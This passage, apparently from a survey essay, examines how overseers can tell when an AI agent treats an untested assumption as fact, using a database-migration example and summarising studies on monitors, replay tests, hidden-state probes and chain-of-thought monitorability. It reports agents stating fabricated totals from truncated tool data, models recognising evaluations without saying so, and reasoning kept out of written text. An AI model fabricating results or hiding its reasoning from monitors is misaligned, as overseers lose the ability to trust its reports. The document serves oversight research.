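An agent for mathematics and theoretical physics comes closer to what the migration agent needs. In *Solver Agent*, Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026) describe a system that keeps a ledger of its work, and they used the system to prove a theorem in string theory. Before it derives anything, the main agent has to record how it reads the problem as assumption entries in the ledger. These cover its definitions, its conventions and the cases in which it expects the answer to hold. Every later entry lists the earlier ones it depends on, so a reader can trace the final answer back to its assumptions.

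Separate agents review the work. One checks individual steps that the main agent considers pivotal. It sees only the step and the entries that the step cites, which makes a missing premise easier to spot. If the migration agent submitted "the old tables are safe to delete" and cited only the clean backup logs, this reviewer should object that the conclusion doesn't follow. Another reviewer reads the entire ledger before the system releases an answer. Among other things, it is instructed to check that the main agent hasn't overlooked an assumption or strengthened one without recording the change, which is almost exactly the fault in the migration agent's notes.

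When a reviewer rejects a step, the main agent must add a correction and redo any work that relied on the rejected step. Doyle's program would withdraw the dependent conclusions automatically, but in this system a language model has to do it. Morgensztern and colleagues found the system more reliable than an ordinary chat interface, but they give no measurements. They stress that a reviewer's approval isn't a formal proof, and acknowledge that reviewers can examine an assumption only after the agent has written it down.

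### Recovering assumptions that nobody wrote down

One way round this is to look for assumptions in what an agent has produced. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, does so for computer code. Wu counts a proposition as an implicit assumption if

- the request doesn't state it,
- the code behaves as if it were true, and
- some alternative would also satisfy the request but make the code behave differently.

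Suppose someone asks for a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. A model's seven-line answer might return the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, stop at the first pair, and return an empty list if there is none. The request mentions none of these three choices, and all of them meet Wu's definition, whether or not the model considered an alternative.

The migration agent's assumption that the backup was complete also meets the definition. Nobody told the agent this, its plan works only if it is true, and a plan that included a separate copy would also have carried out the instruction. The definition even covers the agent's unstated assumption that both systems use the same time zone.

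Wu's tool asks a language model to list the assumptions in a piece of code, meaning every choice that the request didn't require, and to give an alternative for each. The test set contained 180 programs, about 11 lines long on average, with 676 listed assumptions. Wu scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the listed assumptions a model found with how many of its answers were on the list. The best combination of freely available models scored 0.82 when it only had to find an assumption of the right general kind, such as one about error handling, and 0.66 when it had to identify the specific assumption.

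Even these scores may be too high. GPT-4o wrote the original list of assumptions, and two developers checked only the 111 entries for 30 of the programs. Their check could remove a mistaken entry, but it wasn't designed to find assumptions that GPT-4o had missed. Some assumptions leave little trace in code. One program kept its user accounts in temporary memory, so it would lose them all when it stopped, and the only sign of this was an empty list of users near the top of the code. Models also invented assumptions that had no basis in the code, for instance that login tokens expired after an hour.

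The tool links each assumption to the lines of code that depend on it. If a developer changes an assumption, the tool rewrites only those lines. Its edits were less than half the size of those from rewriting the whole program, but only 83 percent of the edited programs were still valid code, compared with all of the rewritten ones. Most failures happened because changing one assumption broke code linked to another. For example, switching to a safer way of storing passwords could leave behind an error check written for the old one. The tool doesn't record which assumptions depend on each other, and a truth maintenance system would have needed those links to find the outdated check.

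### What a record leaves out

A plan that takes three days is much harder to search for hidden assumptions than 11 lines of code. Almost anything an agent does takes many things for granted, such as that the clock is right, that the administrator's account still exists, and that a file called "customers_final" is the final version. Listing them all would make the few that matter hard to find. If the agent lists only the assumptions it considers doubtful, it will leave out those it never thought to doubt, and a truth maintenance system can't withdraw conclusions that rest on an assumption missing from its records. For example, an agent that assumes two databases use the same time zone, without recording that assumption, could lose a day's orders even if the system works perfectly.

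Even when the agent records a claim, most of these designs store how sure it is but not why it holds the claim. DeepRewind and Solver Agent have a separate type for assumptions, but DeepRewind's rule for committing doesn't use it, and Solver Agent's entries are mostly about how to interpret a problem. In Agent-BRACE and Progression of States, an assumption the agent made because the administrator wasn't answering would look like any other uncertain conclusion.

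Two agents about to delete old tables could both record "the backup covers every table" as probable, even if only one had made its own copy of the tables. An overseer who read only those records couldn't tell which agent to stop.

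## How can an overseer tell that an assumption is being treated as fact?

Suppose three agents are on the third day of the same migration, and each has "backup covers all tables" in its notes. The first restored the backup and counted all 40 tables. The second never tested the backup but still treats the claim as unconfirmed, so it will check before it deletes anything. The third never tested it either but now treats the claim as fact, so it will delete data without checking. An overseer needs to stop only the third agent.

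The overseer can examine how the record of the claim changed, how the agent answers questions, how it responds to contrary evidence, and what happens inside the model. The table shows what each kind of test would plausibly find.

| | Tested the backup | Still assuming | Assumption hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Records** | Certainty rises after a test | Certainty stays the same | Certainty rises without a test |
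| **Question: would it risk $50 to win $1 that the backup is complete?** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Contrary evidence: the backup file is oddly small** | Carries on and cites its count | Checks | May carry on |
| **Internal activity** | No sign of doubt | Perhaps some sign of doubt | Probably no sign of doubt |

Only the log clearly shows whether an agent tested the backup or came to treat an assumption about it as fact, so an overseer who starts with a different check still has to search the log.

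### Comparing earlier and later records

An overseer can find hardening in the records by putting every statement of the claim in order and looking for a point where it becomes more certain. The overseer then checks the log for an observation that justifies the change, such as a count of restored tables. In the migration, "assuming for now" becomes "covers all tables" overnight, but the log for those hours contains only one more clean run of the backup job, which doesn't show that every table was included.

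This works only if the original wording still exists. Compaction replaces the text the model reads, but the program can keep the full history on disk. An overseer can save time by starting from the irreversible deletion and working backwards through the few claims it depends on, instead of reading the whole history.

A second model can check the log if its instructions are precise. Kwon asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether each memory would mislead a later reader, and the model missed most of the misleading ones. An overseer could instead ask for specific evidence, such as the log line that records a test of a backup. The model must then quote a line the overseer can read, or report that it found none.

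Comparing records can't catch a claim that the agent stated as fact from the start, because the wording never becomes more certain. Agents make many such claims when a tool gives them incomplete data.

### Partial results that look complete

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks that involved reading files, querying databases and fetching web data, and deliberately broke the agents' tools. They planned one of nine faults for each run. Some faults produced an obvious error, such as a refusal to open a file. Another returned only part of the data, as though nothing were wrong. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750.

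The agents gave a correct answer in 45.6 percent of 2,100 runs. In 37.1 percent, they reported that they couldn't get the data or gave no result, and in 17.3 percent they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate of wrong or unsupported answers rose to 38.3 percent when the tool was set to return truncated data. It was 15.3 percent when the tool refused permission, and in most runs under that condition the agent admitted that it had failed.

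To test whether the content of the tool's reply made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues varied only that content and kept the tool and the timing the same. When the reply contained misleading partial data, the agent gave a false answer 35.2 percent of the time and explicitly refused 16 percent of the time.

An agent that adds up half a table is assuming it has the whole table, usually without writing this down. It also rarely rechecks the data. In 91 percent of the runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. An instruction never to invent values reduced false answers overall but didn't help with truncated data, because an agent can follow it without noticing that half the rows are missing.

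Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a stronger model that reviews each step once an error has appeared and can tell the agent to change its approach. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main figures appear in any tool result and recalculates sums and averages. If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once. The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and lowered the share of false answers from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. It made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps.

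Much of the benefit comes from having code do the final check. An early version of the monitor instead asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

The monitor helped least with truncated data, where false answers fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs, because it acts only after an error and a truncated result doesn't produce one. The check on figures doesn't help either, since an agent that receives only half the rows can still add them correctly.

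The migration agent could make the same mistake even if it did test the backup. Suppose it queries the old database for a list of tables, and the tool returns 39 of the 40 names. It restores the backup, finds the same 39 tables, and concludes that the backup is complete. Both lists come from real tool results, so the monitor would approve the claim. To catch the error, an overseer needs an independent count, such as one from the company's inventory.

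*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), another study of broken tools, recommends checking values as they enter the agent's context instead of only counting errors. It also found that agents that noticed a fault were only modestly more likely to recover from it.

The two studies differ on whether reasoning makes agents safer. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing, false answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of the same model families, and found that the reasoning versions treated fewer results as problems and recovered no more often. Both findings could be true, because a model trained for reasoning differs from the ordinary version in more than whether it reasons in writing. An overseer still shouldn't assume that a reasoning model will notice missing data.

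### Listing assumptions for review

An overseer has less to reconstruct if the agent lists its assumptions as it makes them. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes this for computer security, where agents may write patches or change firewall rules faster than people can review them. Dykstra accepts that nobody will fully understand such systems and sets out conditions for making a partial understanding accountable. It must have a clear scope and explicit assumptions, and people must be able to inspect the evidence and see what remains unknown. Someone must be responsible, and someone must be able to act on the information. The organisation must keep all this up to date as the system changes.

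For the migration, the entry might look like this:

```
CLAIM:       the old tables are safe to delete
ASSUMES:     the nightly backup covers all tables
EVIDENCE:    backup logs for three nights (no list of tables)
UNKNOWN:     which tables the job copies
RESPONSIBLE: database administrator
REOPEN IF:   the backup settings change, or a restore finds a gap
```

A reviewer who knows nothing about databases can still see that the evidence doesn't address the unknown. Each assumption is now a separate item that a person can approve, reject or send back for testing.

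Dykstra also proposes measuring evidence linkage and invalidation latency. In the migration, evidence linkage would concern whether someone can trace "safe to delete" back to the observations behind it. Invalidation latency would be the delay between an assumption failing and someone withdrawing the claims that rest on it. If the administrator reports at nine that the job skips a table, but the team due to wipe the old server doesn't hear until eleven, a wipe at ten destroys the original table.

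Dykstra argues that people signal uncertainty by saying "I don't know" or by hedging in ways their colleagues have learned to read, while current AI systems write in almost the same tone whether or not they have good grounds for a claim. A list of assumptions could supply some of the missing cues.

However, an agent may add entries to the list faster than a reviewer can read them. Sorting them by expected loss would help. The backup assumption, with an expected loss of four hours on day three, would come well ahead of one that puts ten minutes of work at risk. Dykstra's proposal is conceptual, so it doesn't show how carefully reviewers would read such a list. The list would also leave out assumptions that the agent never noticed.

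### Asking about the claim for another purpose

An overseer can check whether an agent still limits an assumption to its original purpose by asking about it in a different context, because acceptance depends on context and belief doesn't. For the backup, that means a setting where the migration's deadline doesn't matter. For example, the company's insurer might want to know how likely a full restore of each system is to fail. An agent that is still only assuming the backup works should put the chance at about 10 percent. If it answers that the risk is negligible, it has either tested the backup or started treating the assumption as fact.

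A bet makes the answer more precise. Suppose the agent wins $1 if the backup is complete and loses $50 if it isn't. With a credence of 0.9, it should expect to lose $4.10 and refuse. It should accept only if its credence is above 50/51, or about 0.98. This is close to the 0.9875 at which a half-hour check before the deletion stops being worthwhile, so the bet roughly tests whether the agent is confident enough to delete without checking.

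Smolin and Wilder's results give some reason to trust the answers, at least for one-off decisions. But answers vary from run to run, so an overseer should ask several copies. If five copies all answer without qualification, the agent probably doesn't hedge half the time, because an agent that did would produce this result only about 3 percent of the time. An agent that hedged one time in five would produce it 33 percent of the time. Each copy also has to reread the whole context. For a history as long as that of He's sample agent, five copies would read about 1.7 million tokens in total.

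Once the agent has answered, the overseer can ask what it saw that would have been different if a table were missing from the backup. This question should come last because it hints at the problem. An agent that tested the backup can point to a count of 40 tables.

An agent can give a cautious answer and still act without caution. The migration agent could tell the insurer that there is a 10 percent risk and delete the tables an hour later, just as Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its doubt and then ignored it in Kwon's access decisions.

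An agent's explanation of its own behaviour can also be wrong. Dykstra warns that explanations in ordinary language may be incomplete, or may be made up afterwards and not match what caused the output. If the overseer asks the migration agent why it made no separate copy, it might answer that the backup covers everything. But it might have skipped the copy because it was following an old migration plan with no such step. The overseer would then be examining a reason that played no part in the decision.

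The agent may also realise that the question is a test. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of the runs of one test, whether it was being evaluated. An offer of a bet halfway through a database migration would look odd, but a routine form from the insurer would measure the same credence and look more like ordinary work.

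### Giving a copy of the agent contrary evidence

An overseer can also test how an agent responds to evidence against its assumption, using Woolford and Suzuki's technique of replaying a run from a chosen moment. The overseer copies the migration run just before the deletion, adds the evidence to the copy's context, and lets the copy continue until it either runs a check or requests the deletion. The program then stops the copy before it can delete anything.

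The overseer learns more from adding a weak clue than a strong one. If the overseer tells the copy that a restore returned only 39 tables, almost any agent should abandon the assumption, even one that had been treating it as fact. The oddly small backup file is a weaker clue. The table shows what an agent that follows the checking rule would do after seeing that file, depending on how sure it was beforehand, with the same chances as before.

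| Credence before the clue | Decision without the clue | Credence after the clue | Expected loss without a check | Decision with the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | Check | 0.77 | 9.1 hours | Check |
| **0.99** | Skip the check | 0.974 | 1.05 hours | Check |
| **0.999** | Skip the check | 0.997 | 0.11 hours | Skip the check |

An agent that checks its assumption without the clue isn't treating that assumption as fact. One that checks only with the clue has become too confident but still responds to evidence. If the agent doesn't check in either case, the overseer should look for the test that made it so sure, and stop the agent if there wasn't one.

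The overseer also needs to give some copies an irrelevant fact, because any added text can change what a model does. Even neutral sentences sometimes had this effect in Okcu and colleagues' maze. If nine of ten copies check after reading about the small file, and one of ten checks after reading about the weather, the clue about the file probably made the difference.

An agent that overreacts to new results, as Akke and colleagues' models did, would drop even a well-supported belief, so a change of plan doesn't show that the agent was still treating the claim as an assumption. The Martingale score can measure such tendencies over many questions, but an overseer can't use it to tell whether an agent has become too sure of one particular backup.

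Restoring the old warning may be a better test for hardening. The overseer gives some copies of the agent its first note, which includes a reminder to confirm before deleting anything, and leaves the others with the list of facts. If the copies with the note stop to check and the others go ahead, the lost warning explains the difference. The note contains no new evidence about the backup, so it shouldn't change the plan of an agent that has properly accounted for its own history.

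Replaying a run in this way requires saved histories and perhaps dozens of model calls for each claim. Someone must also suspect the claim and keep the invented fact out of the real agent's memory store. In the backup example, the overseer could use the same half-hour to restore the backup and count its tables. Kwon's agents also made the right decisions once they had a second source to consult. Testing the agent is more useful when a direct check would take a lot of time or money, or when the overseer wants to know whether the agent generally handles its assumptions badly.

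### Measuring whether an agent has settled

A model's internal activity might reveal that an agent has settled on an approach before its text does. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta looked for signs of this in an agent that used the model Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions by searching for documents and reading them. The agent attempted each of 100 questions ten times, with some randomness so that the runs could differ.

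At each step, the agent wrote a thought, took an action and received a result. Mehta and Datta recorded the model's hidden state at the last token the agent wrote in each step. The hidden state is a list of 8,192 numbers that one layer of the model computes as it processes the text. They then compared the states from every pair of runs on the same question, using a similarity score that is 1 when two states point in the same direction.

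They also measured how much the number of steps varied between runs of the same question, relative to the average. If the runs all took 12 or 13 steps, the agent's behaviour was stable, while runs of five and 25 steps would indicate that it hadn't settled on one way of working.

At step 4, questions with more similar hidden states tended to have more stable behaviour. The correlation between similarity and variation in behaviour was −0.35, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so similarity accounted for about 12 percent of the differences in stability. Mehta and Datta searched 55 combinations of steps and layers to find this result, which makes a chance finding more likely. But the result remained statistically significant after a correction for the search, and they found the same pattern in two other models and on a second set of questions.

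They then built a monitor that reads the hidden states from partial runs and predicts whether the agent's behaviour on a question will be stable. With three runs per question, its AUROC was 0.81, meaning that it would rank a stable question and a variable one correctly 81 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. With ten runs, the AUROC was 0.97. Both figures come from an easier version of the task that left out the middle 60 percent of questions. When the monitor had to divide all the questions into a more stable and a less stable half, its best AUROC on the same model was 0.85.

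The monitor detects that an agent has settled, which can happen whether the agent is right or wrong. Much of the similarity in hidden states between runs came from the agents retrieving similar text, and those runs also behaved alike. Text similarity predicted stability better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta accounted for the full text, the hidden states added almost nothing to the prediction. The relationship also disappeared on hard questions, where an overseer would most want a warning.

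The measure also could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly with 21 on which it usually gave the same wrong answer. The average similarity was 0.90 for the first group and 0.93 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, they told the agent at step 3 to commit to a strategy. Its behaviour became 28 percent less variable than with a neutral text of the same length, but its answers were no more accurate.

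If an overseer ran the migration agent three times on the first evening, all three runs would read the same clean logs and might well leave out the separate copy. The monitor would report that the agent had settled, whether or not the backup was complete. Mehta and Datta suggest using the signal to decide where more runs, evidence or human review would help, and insist on a separate check of the result. For assumptions, the signal would be most useful alongside the log, since a settled plan that rests on an untested claim is a good candidate for review.

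The method also requires access to the model's internal activity and several runs of the same task. Repeated runs are practical when the task is answering a question, but a company can't repeat the migration of its live database just to see whether the runs agree.

### Translating internal activity into text

Another method is meant to show what the internal activity is about. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes a piece of internal activity in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt version is close to the original, so the description has to include useful information about the original.

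When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to support these findings with other methods, because training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the activity, not directly for being accurate or easy to understand.

An overseer could read such a description when the migration agent requests the deletion. If the description mentioned an unconfirmed backup and the agent's text didn't, the overseer would have a strong reason to stop the deletion. This could catch an agent that leaves a doubt out of its report.

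But an agent may no longer doubt that the backup is complete, because its notes list this as a fact. An accurate translation of its internal activity would then probably describe a complete backup. The translation might still help an overseer find assumptions that the agent never put into words, such as that both systems use the same time zone, provided the model represents them at all.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from completely explaining a model's mechanisms to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect internal activity. These can catch problems that a model's text doesn't reveal, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

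### Reasoning that agents don't write down

Most overseers depend on text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended reading this reasoning as one safety measure among others, but warned that this would miss some misbehaviour and might stop working as developers changed their models.

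AISI now finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. One reason is that models can do more without writing their reasoning down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, working this way, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

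Deciding that a backup is probably good enough takes much less than 40 minutes of thought. An agent could consider that the backup might have a gap, dismiss the concern, and write only "Proceeding with deletion". The overseer could not tell from the text whether the agent had considered the risk or overlooked it.

Researchers at OpenAI expect a model's written reasoning to become a weaker guide to its thinking as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predicted text better before further training could also do more unwritten reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. The researchers acknowledge that unwritten reasoning is an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor.

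Developers may be able to counteract some of this through training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it improved all three. It also helped models that didn't have this problem.

That reward may not be enough to expose a working assumption. "I will now delete the old tables" predicts the agent's next action very well but doesn't mention the backup. A monitor looking for bad intentions wouldn't find any there. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes among the things that overseers may need to detect. The migration agent's mistake is that it didn't run a test, and a monitor has to know that the deletion requires one to notice this.
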